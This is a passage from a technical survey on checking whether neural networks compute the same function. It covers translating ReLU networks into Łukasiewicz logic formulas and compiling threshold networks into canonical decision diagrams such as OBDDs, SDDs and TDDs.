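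They begin by replacing every ReLU with copies of the *clipped ReLU* σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)). Because the inputs lie in the unit cube, each neuron receives at most some finite value B. If B > 1, then for all t ≤ B

max(0, t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + … + σ(t − ⌈B⌉ + 1),

where ⌈B⌉ is B rounded up. If B ≤ 1, a single σ(t) is enough. Going layer by layer from the input, this turns the network into one whose neurons all output values between 0 and 1.

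The next step finds a formula for each clipped neuron σ(f), where f is an affine function with integer coefficients. If the coefficient of x in f is positive, let g = f − x. Then

σ(f) = (σ(g) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(g + 1).

To check this, suppose −1 < g ≤ 0. Then σ(g) = 0 and σ(g + 1) = g + 1, so the right-hand side is x ⊙ (g + 1) = max(0, g + x). If 0 < g < 1, the right-hand side is g ⊕ x = min(1, g + x). Both sides are 0 when g ≤ −1 and 1 when g ≥ 1. If the coefficient of x is negative, the identity σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f) makes it positive. Each use of the main identity brings one coefficient closer to zero, so the procedure ends after finitely many steps.

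Take the function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the unit interval, written with integer weights as max(0, 2x) − 2·max(0, 2x − 1). The first ReLU reaches 2, so it becomes σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1), and the second becomes σ(2x − 1). Collecting terms leaves σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1). The identity gives x ⊕ x for the first of these neurons, x ⊙ x for the second, and p ⊙ ¬q for an output neuron that computes σ(p − q). Substituting the first two formulas for p and q gives

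(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

At x = ¾ this is 1 ⊙ ½ = ½, as it should be.

The formulas can become very long. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to m, its formula may contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, which is over a million for m = 20. Substitution multiplies the lengths, so applying the function above to its own output s times gives a formula with 4ˢ occurrences of x. A network with one hidden layer needs weights of size 2ˢ to compute the same function, which makes the length of its formula doubly exponential in s. Zhang and Bölcskei also built networks from random formulas with 4 to 14 variable occurrences and then extracted formulas from those networks. The extracted formulas had almost the original length, whereas shallow networks for the same functions led to much longer ones.

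Related work keeps formulas short by restricting the neurons. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks in which weights are −1, 0 or 1 and each neuron translates directly into a logical formula. For example, σ(x − y) translates to x ⊙ ¬y.

### Keeping the layers

Substituting every neuron's formula into the next layer produces one long string, and the architecture disappears. On the unit interval the networks

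max(0, max(0, 4x − 3) + max(0, 2x − 1) − 1),

max(0, 3·max(0, 2x − 1) − 2)

both compute max(0, 6x − 5). Their architectures differ, but each yields six copies of x joined by ⊙, and the two strings differ only in where the brackets stand.

Zhang and Bölcskei therefore stop before the substitution and keep a *substitution graph*. The graph has the same layers as the clipped network, and each node holds the short formula for its neuron, with variables that stand for the previous layer's outputs. Three operations change the graph without changing the function it represents. The first applies an axiom to the formula at a single node. The second collapses a layer by substituting its formulas into those of the next layer. The third reverses this by expanding a node's formula into two layers.

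The axioms include the commutative and associative laws for ⊕ and ⊙, the rules for 0 and 1, double negation, De Morgan's laws, and the laws x ⊕ ¬x = 1 and x ⊙ ¬x = 0. A less familiar axiom is

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x,

whose two sides both equal max(x, y). Adding the law x ⊕ x = x would turn the system into Boolean algebra.

We can use the less familiar axiom to turn max(0, x − y) + max(0, y) into max(0, y − x) + max(0, x). The left-hand side of the axiom is spread over two layers of the graph, with x ⊙ ¬y at a hidden node and ⊕ at the output. We collapse the hidden layer, apply the axiom at the one remaining node, and expand again. After the collapse, that node holds a formula for max(x, y). No clipped neuron can compute max(x, y), because the function's gradient takes two different nonzero values, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a clipped neuron's gradient takes at most one. A derivation between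 two networks may therefore pass through graphs that don't correspond to any network.

At the end of the derivation, each node again carries the formula of a single clipped neuron, so an algorithm can extract the neuron's weights and bias from it. The algorithm then converts the clipped neurons back into ReLUs using σ(t) = max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1), merges duplicate neurons and deletes those whose outgoing weights have cancelled.

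### Removing a dead branch

Zhang and Bölcskei illustrate pruning with a network on two inputs whose formula is

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)).

Its first hidden layer computes x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), ¬x ⊙ y = max(0, y − x) and x ⊙ ¬y = max(0, x − y). A neuron in the second layer combines the last two with ⊙. The commutative and associative laws regroup this branch, and the remaining steps are short:

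(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y)) = (x ⊙ y) ⊕ (0 ⊙ 0) = (x ⊙ y) ⊕ 0 = x ⊙ y.

The simplified formula corresponds to a network with the single neuron max(0, x + y − 1), which computes exactly the same function.

The dead branch's two inputs each range from 0 to 1 but are never positive together, so the second-layer neuron receives |x − y| − 1, which is at most zero. Simple interval bounds would miss this because they treat the inputs as independent, which allows the neuron to receive as much as 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

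### Every equivalence is a derivation

It is easy to check that the axioms preserve truth functions. Chang proved the converse in the late 1950s. If two formulas have the same truth function, finitely many applications of the axioms turn one into the other. This is called a *completeness theorem* because it shows that no further axioms are necessary. For Boolean formulas, completeness follows by reducing both formulas to the same truth table, but a Łukasiewicz formula has infinitely many possible inputs, so the proof needs more algebra.

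Chang's theorem and extraction together give the main result of Zhang and Bölcskei. Two *non-degenerate* networks with integer weights and biases and outputs in [0, 1] agree on the whole unit cube exactly when the axioms turn the substitution graph of one into that of the other. A network is non-degenerate if every hidden neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight and is positive at some input in the cube and zero at another, and no two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias. Recovering a network exactly from its graph requires this condition, but the derivation itself also works for degenerate networks such as the one with the dead branch.

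We can try this on the clipping networks D(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) and S(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). On [0, 1] both just compute x, so take the interval from −1 to 2 instead and set x = 3u − 1, with u between 0 and 1. This gives

D: max(0, 1 − max(0, 2 − 3u)),

S: max(0, 3u − 1) − max(0, 3u − 2).

After collecting terms, S becomes the single clipped neuron σ(3u − 1), with the formula

p = ((u ⊙ u) ⊕ u) ⊙ (u ⊕ u).

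The inner neuron of D reaches 2, so it splits into σ(2 − 3u) and σ(1 − 3u). De Morgan's laws then give the formula p ⊙ (u ⊕ u ⊕ u) for D. The factor u ⊕ u ⊕ u does not change the formula's value, because p is positive only when u > ⅓, where the factor equals 1. Chang's theorem guarantees that the factor can be removed using the axioms, but it does not give the steps.

### Symmetries within and across layers

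Each axiom is also an identity between small ReLU networks. Zhang and Bölcskei sort these identities into four tiers:

| Tier | Example | The same identity with ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | x ⊙ ¬x = 0 | max(0, x + (1 − x) − 1) = 0 |
| Permutation | x ⊙ y = y ⊙ x | max(0, x + y − 1) = max(0, y + x − 1) |
| Deep | x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z | max(0, x + max(0, y + z − 1) − 1) = max(0, max(0, x + y − 1) + z − 1) |
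| Scaling | ½(x ⊙ ¬y) = ½x ⊙ ¬½y | ½·max(0, x − y) = max(0, ½x − ½y) |

The degenerate identities mostly remove constant or redundant parts of a network. Permutation and scaling are the two standard symmetries, but scaling is an axiom only for rational or real weights. Integer networks can still be rescaled by whole numbers, as in 2·max(0, t) = max(0, 2t), but this follows from the other axioms.

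Deep identities involve neurons in more than one layer. In the associative law x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z, the inner neuron on the left side bends where y + z = 1. At those inputs the outer neuron receives x − 1, which is never positive, so the bend does not appear in the output. The hidden symmetries of networks with two hidden layers work the same way.

The axiom for max(x, y) also belongs to the deep tier, because writing out its operations nests one ReLU inside another. But the outer ReLU never clips, since max(x, y) is at most 1, so the axiom reduces to max(0, x − y) + y = max(0, y − x) + x. This is a case of the identity max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, which produces exceptional pairs of networks with one hidden layer. So not every axiom in this tier needs several layers to take effect.

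### Rational weights, real weights and grids

Trained networks rarely have integer weights. For rational weights, Zhang and Bölcskei use Gerla's *Rational Łukasiewicz logic*, which adds an operation that divides a truth value by n for each positive integer n. If s is a common denominator of a neuron's weights and bias, then

σ(t) = (σ(st) + σ(st − 1) + … + σ(st − s + 1))/s,

so s neurons with integer weights replace the original one. For real weights, they use a logic that allows multiplication by any number between 0 and 1. Both logics have their own completeness theorems, so the equivalence between equal functions and derivations carries over. With real weights it also extends to any bounded box and any output range, because an affine change of variables can move both to the interval from 0 to 1.

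The inputs can also be restricted to multiples of 1/k. More networks then become equivalent, and the logic needs more axioms, such as the law that adding k + 1 copies of x with ⊕ gives the same result as adding k copies. For k = 1 this law is x ⊕ x = x, and the logic is Boolean. The formulas x and x ⊕ x agree at 0 and 1 but differ at ½, so they are equivalent when k = 1 but not when k = 2. Taking k = 2ᵇ gives the grid of b-bit fixed-point arithmetic.

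### Why the graph is not a canonical form

Zhang and Bölcskei prove that extracting the graph of a non-degenerate network and constructing a network from it returns the original with the same weights. Different non-degenerate networks therefore have different graphs, even if they compute the same function, so the graph is not a canonical form of the function. Swapping two hidden neurons changes the graph, as does replacing one of the two architectures for max(0, 6x − 5) with the other. The graphs are a normal form, which Zhang and Bölcskei describe as highly non-unique.

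Their theorem would yield a canonical form if a set of rewriting rules always terminated at the same formula, regardless of the order in which the rules were applied. Boolean formulas have such rules, which produce an "or" of "ands" with one "and" for each true row of the truth table. No such set is known for Łukasiewicz formulas. They have canonical forms built from maxima and minima of clipped affine functions, but the known methods construct these from the linear pieces, as with the lattice forms, rather than by rewriting.

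### How long a derivation can be

Without such rules, a program can still list all derivations that start from one formula until the other appears. This search always ends if the formulas are equivalent, and a program can compute a bound on how long it takes. Up to renaming variables, only finitely many pairs of formulas have a given length, so the program could decide which pairs are equivalent, find a derivation for each, and use the longest to set the bound. This bound is useless in practice, and Zhang and Bölcskei leave open whether an explicit algorithm can construct a derivation directly.

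Short derivations probably do not always exist. A formula is *valid* if its value is 1 at every input, so it is equivalent to the constant 1. *Complexity of Abduction in Łukasiewicz Logic* (2025) reports that deciding validity is coNP-complete, as in Boolean logic. Suppose every pair of equivalent formulas had a derivation whose total length, counting every symbol in every step, was polynomial in the length of the pair. The derivation would then be a short certificate of equivalence that an algorithm could check step by step. This would put validity in NP, and because validity is coNP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

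Changing the proof system does not avoid this problem. The argument applies to any system whose proofs an algorithm can check in polynomial time, including the calculi in *Sequent and Hypersequent Calculi for Abelian and Lukasiewicz Logics*. Flattening a network adds a further difficulty, because the resulting formula may already be exponentially longer than the network.

### A representation of polynomial size

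*A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) removes this second difficulty. It represents a network with rational weights and a clipped output by a formula φ and a finite set Φ of side conditions, which are formulas that must have the value 1. Both φ and Φ may contain auxiliary variables in addition to the inputs. The pair represents a function f if, for every input x, some choice of auxiliary values satisfies Φ, and every such choice gives φ the value f(x).

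Side conditions make division possible in plain Łukasiewicz logic. Write a → b for ¬a ⊕ b, which has the value 1 exactly when a ≤ b, and a ↔ b for a formula that has the value 1 exactly when a = b. The conditions

T ↔ ¬(T ⊕ T),  Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ↔ X,  Z → T

force T = ⅓ and then Z = X/3. The last condition is necessary because, when X = 1, any Z from ⅓ to 1 satisfies the middle one.

Auxiliary variables also avoid repeating formulas. Ten variables are enough to add up 1,000 copies of a formula. The first equals the formula, each later one doubles the previous one with ⊕, and a sum of some of them gives the result. Each neuron's output also gets its own variable, which the next layer can use instead of a copy of the whole formula. Without auxiliary variables, applying the rising and falling function 20 times in a row gives a formula with 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, occurrences of x. With them, each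 application adds only a fixed number of short formulas.

The one remaining source of exponential growth is replacing a ReLU with clipped copies. A neuron whose output can reach a million would need about a million copies, although that number can be written in 20 bits. Preto and Finger avoid the copies by rescaling the neuron. They add its positive weights and its bias to get an upper bound M on its output, divide its weights and bias by M, and multiply its outgoing weights by M. The output then lies between 0 and 1, and the number of neurons stays the same.

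Their example network has hidden neurons max(0, (4/3)x − y) and max(0, x − y + ½), and clips the sum of the neurons' outputs plus ½. The neurons are bounded by 4/3 and 3/2, so the rescaled neurons are σ(x − ¾y) and σ(⅔x − ⅔y + ⅓), with outgoing weights 4/3 and 3/2. At x = ⅛, y = ½, these output 0 and 1/12, and the rescaled network returns (3/2)·(1/12) + ½ = ⅝, the same as the original.

Preto and Finger prove that the whole construction takes polynomial time, so the result has polynomial size. They tested it on random networks against their earlier region-based method and an adaptation of Zhang and Bölcskei's method that also uses side conditions. The new method was faster than both, and its output was shorter than that of the adaptation. For networks with ten hidden layers of 50 neurons, it took less than five seconds on average. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the program rescales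 in floating-point arithmetic and rounds the results to fractions with bounded numerators and denominators. Its output may therefore describe a slightly different network, which matters when checking exact equality.

Auxiliary variables make it harder to compare two networks. Suppose the networks' representations are (H₁, Φ₁) and (H₂, Φ₂), with the same input variables but separate auxiliary ones. H₁ and H₂ are distinct single variables, so they are never equivalent as formulas, and a checker cannot apply Chang's theorem to them directly. All the information about the networks is in the side conditions Φ₁ and Φ₂. The networks agree on the cube exactly when Φ₁ and Φ₂ together *entail* H₁ ↔ H₂, meaning that every assignment that satisfies all the conditions also gives H₁ ↔ H₂ the value 1.

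One formula can entail another even when the implication between them is not valid. For example, p entails p ⊙ p, because both are 1 when p is 1, but the implication p → (p ⊙ p) has the value ½ at p = ½. Conclusions can still be derived from premises, and *Drawing Sound Conclusions from Unsound Premises* (2011) treats the definition of consequence by truth values as equivalent to the definition by derivations.

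*Complexity of Abduction in Łukasiewicz Logic* reports that entailment from finitely many premises is coNP-complete, like validity, so it is no harder in the worst case. *Rational Lukasiewicz logic and DMV-algebras* (2012) uses this fact to show that adding division leaves the complexity of validity unchanged. It replaces a formula that contains division with an ordinary formula and a finite set of premises. A network checker therefore has a much shorter problem to solve, but the comparison is still hard in the worst case. Preto and Finger timed only the construction, so their experiments don't show how quickly a solver could compare two networks in this form.

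## Compiling networks with Boolean inputs into decision diagrams

Łukasiewicz logic becomes Boolean logic when 0 and 1 are the only truth values. Boolean functions have a canonical form that works well in practice, the decision diagram that Bryant proposed in 1986. A network computes a Boolean function if its inputs are 0 or 1 and its neurons have *step* activations. Such a neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, w·x ≥ T, and 0 otherwise. The weights can be any real numbers. Translating the network into a diagram once, so that later questions can be answered quickly, is an example of *knowledge compilation*.

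### Why the reduced diagram is unique

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) represents a Boolean function as a flow chart. Each inner node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for the value 0 and one for the value 1. The variables come in the same order on every path, although a path may skip some of them. Every path ends at one of two leaves, labelled 0 and 1, and the leaf's label is the function's value.

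Two rules shrink the diagram without changing its function:

- If two nodes test the same variable and have the same 0-child and the same 1-child, merge them.
- If both edges of a node lead to the same child, delete the node and send its incoming edges to that child.

An OBDD is *reduced* when neither rule applies. For a fixed variable order, each function has exactly one reduced OBDD, because two different nodes of a reduced OBDD never compute the same function of the remaining variables. Suppose some pairs did, and take one as close to the leaves as possible. Each node's function must depend on the variable it tests. Otherwise its two children would compute the same function and, being closer to the leaves, would be the same node, so the second rule would apply. Both nodes therefore test the same variable, the first one on which their common function depends. Their 0-children compute the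 same function, so they are the same node, and so are their 1-children. The first rule would then apply, which contradicts the assumption that the OBDD is reduced.

The nodes therefore correspond one to one to *subfunctions*, the functions that remain after fixing the first few variables. These depend only on the function and the variable order, not on how a program built the diagram. A program can check two functions for equivalence in linear time by walking through both diagrams in parallel from the top. If it keeps all diagrams in one table without duplicate nodes, equal functions share their top node, and the check takes a single step.

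### One neuron

To compile a neuron, a program reads the inputs in order and keeps track of how much of the threshold is still missing. The table does this for two neurons with different weights:

| Inputs read so far | Missing from x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 | Missing from 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 3 | Remaining function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | The whole neuron |
| x₁ = 0 | 2 | 3 | x₂ and x₃ |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | x₂ or x₃ |
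| x₁ = x₂ = 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| One of x₁, x₂ is 1 | 1 | 1 | x₃ |
| x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The last column is the same for both neurons, so both have the same OBDD, with one node for x₁, two for x₂ and one for x₃. Different missing amounts within one neuron can also leave the same function of the remaining inputs. In 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 4, the missing amount is 1 after x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 2 after x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Setting x₃ = 1 adds 2, which is enough in both cases, so the output is x₃ in both and the first rule merges the two nodes. The result is the same four-node diagram.

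Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) show in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* that, for n inputs and integer weights, this method takes O(nW) time and produces an OBDD with O(nW) nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The method fills in a table with a row for each input and a column for each possible amount still needed to reach the threshold. Each cell is a node whose two children are cells in the next row.

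This bound is called *pseudo-polynomial* because it is polynomial in the magnitude of the weights but not in the number of digits needed to write them. A 20-bit weight, for example, can be about a million. If the weights are real numbers, the program multiplies them by a constant and drops the remaining decimals, so each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tested this on single 256-input neurons that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in 16 × 16 pixel images. One digit of precision gave about 97.8 percent accuracy and two digits gave 98.6 percent. With five digits, compilation ran out of memory for all ten neurons they tried. The diagram describes the rounded neuron exactly, so identical diagrams prove only that the rounded neurons are equivalent.

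Chan and Darwiche's 2003 method handles real weights without rounding and produces a diagram with O(2^(n/2)) nodes. After i inputs there are at most 2ⁱ subfunctions, one for each setting of those inputs. The other n − i inputs can produce at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ different sums, which divide the possible amounts still needed to reach the threshold into at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1 ranges. Amounts in the same range give the same subfunction, so there are also at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1 subfunctions. The smaller of these two bounds is largest near the middle of the order, where it is about 2^(n/2).

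Exponential running time is probably unavoidable in the worst case. For whole numbers aᵢ and T, the neurons Σaᵢxᵢ ≥ T and Σaᵢxᵢ ≥ T + 1 differ exactly at the inputs that select numbers adding up to T. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the NP-complete subset sum problem, so deciding whether even two single neurons are equivalent is coNP-complete.

Single neurons also have a canonical form that needs no diagram. *Canonicalization of Threshold Logic Representation and Its Applications* (Lee, Lee and Jiang, 2018) gives a procedure that turns a neuron into a linear inequality. Two neurons compute the same function exactly when their inequalities are identical. Interchangeable inputs, such as the three in the example, receive equal weights. The procedure calls a linear programming solver O(m) times, where m is the number of groups of interchangeable inputs. Since m is at most the number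 of inputs, some of the linear programs must take more than polynomial time to set up, unless P = NP. A network of several neurons usually has no such form, because most Boolean functions are not threshold functions.

### The choice of order

The variable order can greatly affect the size of an OBDD, even for one neuron. Suppose a neuron takes the bits of two k-bit numbers X and Y, with weights 2ᵏ⁻¹, …, 2, 1 for each number, and outputs 1 when X + Y ≥ 2ᵏ. This output is the final carry when adding X and Y. If the order puts all bits of X first, the condition left to check is Y ≥ 2ᵏ − X, which is different for each value of X, so for k = 20 the OBDD has more than two million nodes.

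If the variable order instead alternates between the two numbers, starting with their highest bits, the OBDD has 3k − 1 nodes, which is 59 for k = 20. This is because after each pair of bits, the sum has reached the threshold, can no longer reach it, or is short by exactly 2ᵐ, where m is the number of pairs still to come.

Finding the best variable order is NP-hard in general, so programs use heuristics or try several orders. Two networks' OBDDs must use the same order to be compared directly, but a polynomial-time equivalence test also exists for OBDDs with different orders.

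### Sentential decision diagrams

*Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains that a sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on a group of variables at once and treats some of their settings together. The groups come from a *vtree*, a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. Each inner node splits the variables below it into a left and a right group. A corresponding SDD node lists conditions on the left group, exactly one of which holds for any setting, and pairs each with a function of the right group. These conditions and functions are also SDDs.

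For example, if the vtree separates a and b from c and d, the function "(a and b) or (c and d)" needs two branches. If "a and b" holds, the function equals 1. Otherwise, it equals "c and d". Testing a and b individually would distinguish four settings of these variables.

An SDD is *compressed* if no two conditions of a node lead to the same function, and *trimmed* if it has no superfluous nodes. For a fixed vtree, each function has exactly one compressed and trimmed SDD, because each condition must cover exactly the settings of the left group that leave the same function of the right group. An OBDD is the special case in which every left group is a single variable.

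Bova proved in 2016 that SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs. But Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that the canonical SDD can be exponentially larger than the smallest SDD for the same function and vtree. Compression replaces two conditions with their disjunction, which may need a much larger diagram. For the same reason, the conjunction of two canonical SDDs can become exponentially larger when it is made canonical. According to de Colnet and Szeider (2026) in *Factor Rank*, the benefits of canonical SDDs often outweigh this disadvantage in practice.

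### From neurons to a network

The canonical form of a network is a diagram over the network's inputs, in which the hidden neurons no longer appear. Write step(t) for the function that is 1 if t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The networks

step(h₁ − h₂ − 1) with h₁ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 2),

step(h₁ + h₂ − 1) with h₁ = step(x₁ − x₂ − 1), h₂ = step(x₂ − x₁ − 1)

have different hidden neurons. The first computes "(x₁ or x₂) and not (x₁ and x₂)", and the second computes "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)". Both formulas are true exactly when the inputs differ, and both reduce to the same OBDD with three nodes.

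For larger networks, Shi and colleagues proceed in two stages. They first compile each neuron into an OBDD over its own inputs and rewrite the OBDD as a Boolean circuit. A node that tests x becomes "(x and its 1-child) or (not x and its 0-child)". Connecting these circuits in the same way as the neurons gives one circuit for the whole network. This circuit is easy to build but not canonical.

The second stage turns the circuit into an SDD, starting from the inputs. It builds an SDD for each gate's output from the SDDs of the gates that feed it. Once a layer is finished, every neuron in it has an SDD over the network's inputs. Negating an SDD takes linear time, and combining SDDs of sizes s and t with "and" or "or" takes time O(s·t). Each combination is therefore fast, but the sizes can multiply over a long series, and intermediate SDDs may be much larger than the final one.

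Wide layers whose neurons read all the inputs are particularly difficult to compile. Once some inputs are set, each neuron still needs a certain amount to reach its threshold. An OBDD for one neuron needs a node for each such amount that can still affect the output, and an OBDD for a layer of ten neurons may need a node for each combination of ten amounts. After 32 of 64 inputs, the number of combinations can in principle approach 2³², the number of ways to set those 32 inputs.

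For some small networks, no order prevents this explosion. The *hidden weighted bit* function counts how many of its n inputs are 1 and outputs the input at that position, so if five inputs are 1, it outputs x₅. (It outputs 0 if all inputs are 0.) A network with 3n + 1 neurons can compute it. The first layer has the neurons aₖ = step(x₁ + … + xₙ − k) and copies of the inputs. The second has the neurons

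bₖ = step(aₖ − aₖ₊₁ + xₖ − 2),

with aₙ₊₁ = 0, and the output is 1 if any bₖ is 1. Each neuron alone has a small OBDD, but OBDDs for the whole function grow exponentially with n under every variable order. SDDs do better here, since Bova constructed some of size O(n³).

Shi and colleagues compiled networks that had 256 inputs and distinguished between two digits. They trained the networks with sigmoid activations and then replaced the sigmoids with step functions. A 3 × 3 filter swept over the image and produced a 7 × 7 grid, a 2 × 2 filter reduced this to 3 × 3, and one neuron combined the nine values. No neuron had more than nine inputs, so the exact method worked without rounding.

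| Task | Accuracy | SDD nodes | SDD size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

Size here means the number of edges. The last two networks had the same architecture and differed only in the random starting point of training, yet one SDD was eight times as large as the other. All three SDDs are tiny compared with a truth table of 2²⁵⁶ rows. The architecture probably explains much of their small size, because each value in the 3 × 3 grid depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap by only one row or column. The paper does not report compilation times.

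### Other ways to build the diagram

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) also describes a 2019 method by Shih, Darwiche and Choi that learns the diagram from the network's outputs. The program runs the network on chosen inputs and builds an OBDD that fits the results. It then translates the network and the OBDD into Boolean formulas, and a SAT solver looks for an input on which they differ. The program uses any such input to refine the OBDD and repeats the process until the solver shows that none exists, which means the OBDD is correct. For a final diagram with n nodes and m variables, this takes n equivalence checks and 6n² + n·log m runs of the network. The method avoids building diagrams for hidden neurons, but it must solve many equivalence problems to produce a form that makes equivalence easy to check.

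Zhang and colleagues instead use the structure of *binarized* networks, in which weights and signals are +1 or −1. A neuron in such a network is on when at least k of its n inputs match the signs of their weights. For example, a neuron with weights +1, +1 and −1 and threshold 0 is on when at least two of "x₁", "x₂" and "not x₃" are true. The OBDD for an "at least k of n" condition needs at most k(n − k + 1) nodes. Batch normalization, the usual rescaling step between layers, only changes k or reverses the condition.

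The tool BDD4BNN compiles the network one block at a time, where a block is a layer together with its rescaling and sign steps. It builds an OBDD for each neuron and joins them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, into a diagram that relates the block's inputs to its outputs. Joining them this way was about twice as fast as adding one neuron at a time. The tool then links the diagram to the one for the earlier blocks and eliminates the signals in between. It considers only signals that the earlier blocks can produce, which saves work. The result is one OBDD per class, which describes the inputs the network assigns to that class. Comparing these OBDDs for two networks decides top-1 equivalence.

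Zhang and colleagues compiled ten-digit classifiers over their full input space, with a limit of eight hours:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Accuracy | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.23% | about 0 s | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 28.63% | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25.14% | 28 s | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.12% | 3.0 h | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | over 8 h | none |

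Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time, so the networks that the tool could compile completely were poor classifiers. It could compile more useful networks only for images near a given one. For a network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 50 neurons and 87 percent accuracy, the tool took 17 seconds on average to cover all images that differ from a given one in at most four pixels. There are about 15.7 billion such images, and the diagrams had about 494,000 nodes. With up to six changed pixels, the average time rose to about three hours, and one of ten images exceeded the time limit. Two networks with the same diagrams for the images near a given one agree on those images but may disagree on others.

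Wide layers limited BDD4BNN more than large numbers of inputs did. For a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, it failed on all ten images at a distance of six changed pixels. BDD4BNN was still much faster than the learning method, which needed 403 seconds at the same distance for a network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two classes. BDD4BNN took about three seconds for a larger network with 64 inputs.

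Another way to compile single neurons is boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines weak rules into a strong one. In *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) use all 2ⁿ inputs of a neuron, labelled with its outputs, as training examples. The algorithm grows a diagram from the top. It chooses one variable for the next layer, splits every node on it, and merges nodes with similar proportions of positive examples. It stops when the diagram makes no errors. A variable may appear in several layers, so the algorithm needs no variable order in advance, and the result is not an OBDD.

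The size of the diagram is O((n²/ρ⁴)·ln(1/ρ)), where the *margin* ρ is how far the weighted sum stays from the threshold, relative to the total weight. A large margin gives a small diagram, but the bound can be loose. For example, a majority vote of n inputs has margin 1/n, so the bound is of order n⁶·ln n, but its OBDD has only about n²/4 nodes. The running time always grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ, so the method suits neurons with few inputs, such as small image filters.

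Tang and colleagues compared methods on ten networks similar to those of Shi and colleagues. After they joined the neurons' diagrams, the circuits had 1,595 to 4,963 gates with boosting and 3,994 to 6,049 with the exact OBDD method, even though the exact method could use the best of 100 random orders. The method based on rounded weights gave 37,474 to 57,511 gates, possibly because the program left the diagrams unreduced. Rounding probably does not explain the gap, because a reduced OBDD depends only on the neuron's function, and keeping four digits of the weights rarely changes the function of a neuron with nine inputs. None of these circuits are canonical, so a smaller size only makes the later conversion to an SDD easier.

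A fourth route is to write the network as a propositional formula with an extra variable for each hidden neuron, then give this formula to a general-purpose compiler. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) lists several such encodings for binarized and quantized networks, most of them made for verification. A simple compiler builds a small diagram for each clause and conjoins them one by one. The result describes all hidden neurons as well as the inputs and the output, so two equivalent networks with different hidden neurons have different diagrams. Getting a canonical form of the function requires eliminating the extra variables. Eliminating one of them takes polynomial time for OBDDs and SDDs, but eliminating many can make the diagram exponentially larger.

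Compilers can handle larger formulas if they produce circuits that are more general than SDDs and have no fixed vtree, but these circuits are not canonical. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that one such compiler, d4, can process formulas that no SDD compiler can, such as an encoding of 6 × 6 Sudoku, though not of the usual 9 × 9 puzzle.

### Newer canonical diagrams

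In 2026, Capelli and colleagues introduced *tree decision diagrams* (TDDs), which use a vtree like SDDs but have a canonical form that is also the smallest. At each node of the vtree, a TDD groups the settings of the variables below that node into classes, with two settings in the same class if they leave the same function of all other variables. The classes at the left and right branches determine the class one level higher, so evaluation runs from the leaves to the root. For a neuron with unit weights, each class corresponds to the number of inputs below the node that are 1, with counts merged when the difference between them can't affect the output.

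The function and the vtree determine these classes, so the smallest TDD is unique. A polynomial-time algorithm finds it by repeatedly merging nodes that the rest of the diagram uses in the same way. Conjoining two canonical TDDs and making the result canonical also takes polynomial time, which is not true of canonical SDDs.

TDDs are only moderately smaller than OBDDs. Capelli and colleagues describe formulas with n variables that have TDDs of polynomial size but need OBDDs of size at least n^(c·log n) for some constant c. In *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams*, Berkholz and Micun (2026) prove that the gap is never much larger. They also give a polynomial-time equivalence test for TDDs with different vtrees; no such test is known for SDDs. Both TDDs and OBDDs are exponentially large for the hidden weighted bit function.

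Capelli and colleagues also bound the size of a TDD by the *treewidth* of a circuit, a measure of how far its wiring is from a tree. A circuit with treewidth k has a TDD with at most 3ᵏ⁺² nodes at each point of a suitable vtree. This bound may help with networks whose neurons each read a small patch, but not with wide, fully connected layers. Fully connecting two layers of 20 neurons makes the treewidth at least 20, which raises the bound to at least 3²², or about 31 billion nodes at each point.

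De Colnet and Szeider went further with *algebraic* TDDs, which exploit linear relations between subfunctions. Their example is the middle output bit when adding two 2-bit numbers, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. Fixing x₁ and x₂ leaves four different functions of x₃ and x₄:

| x₁, x₂ | Remaining function |
|---|---|
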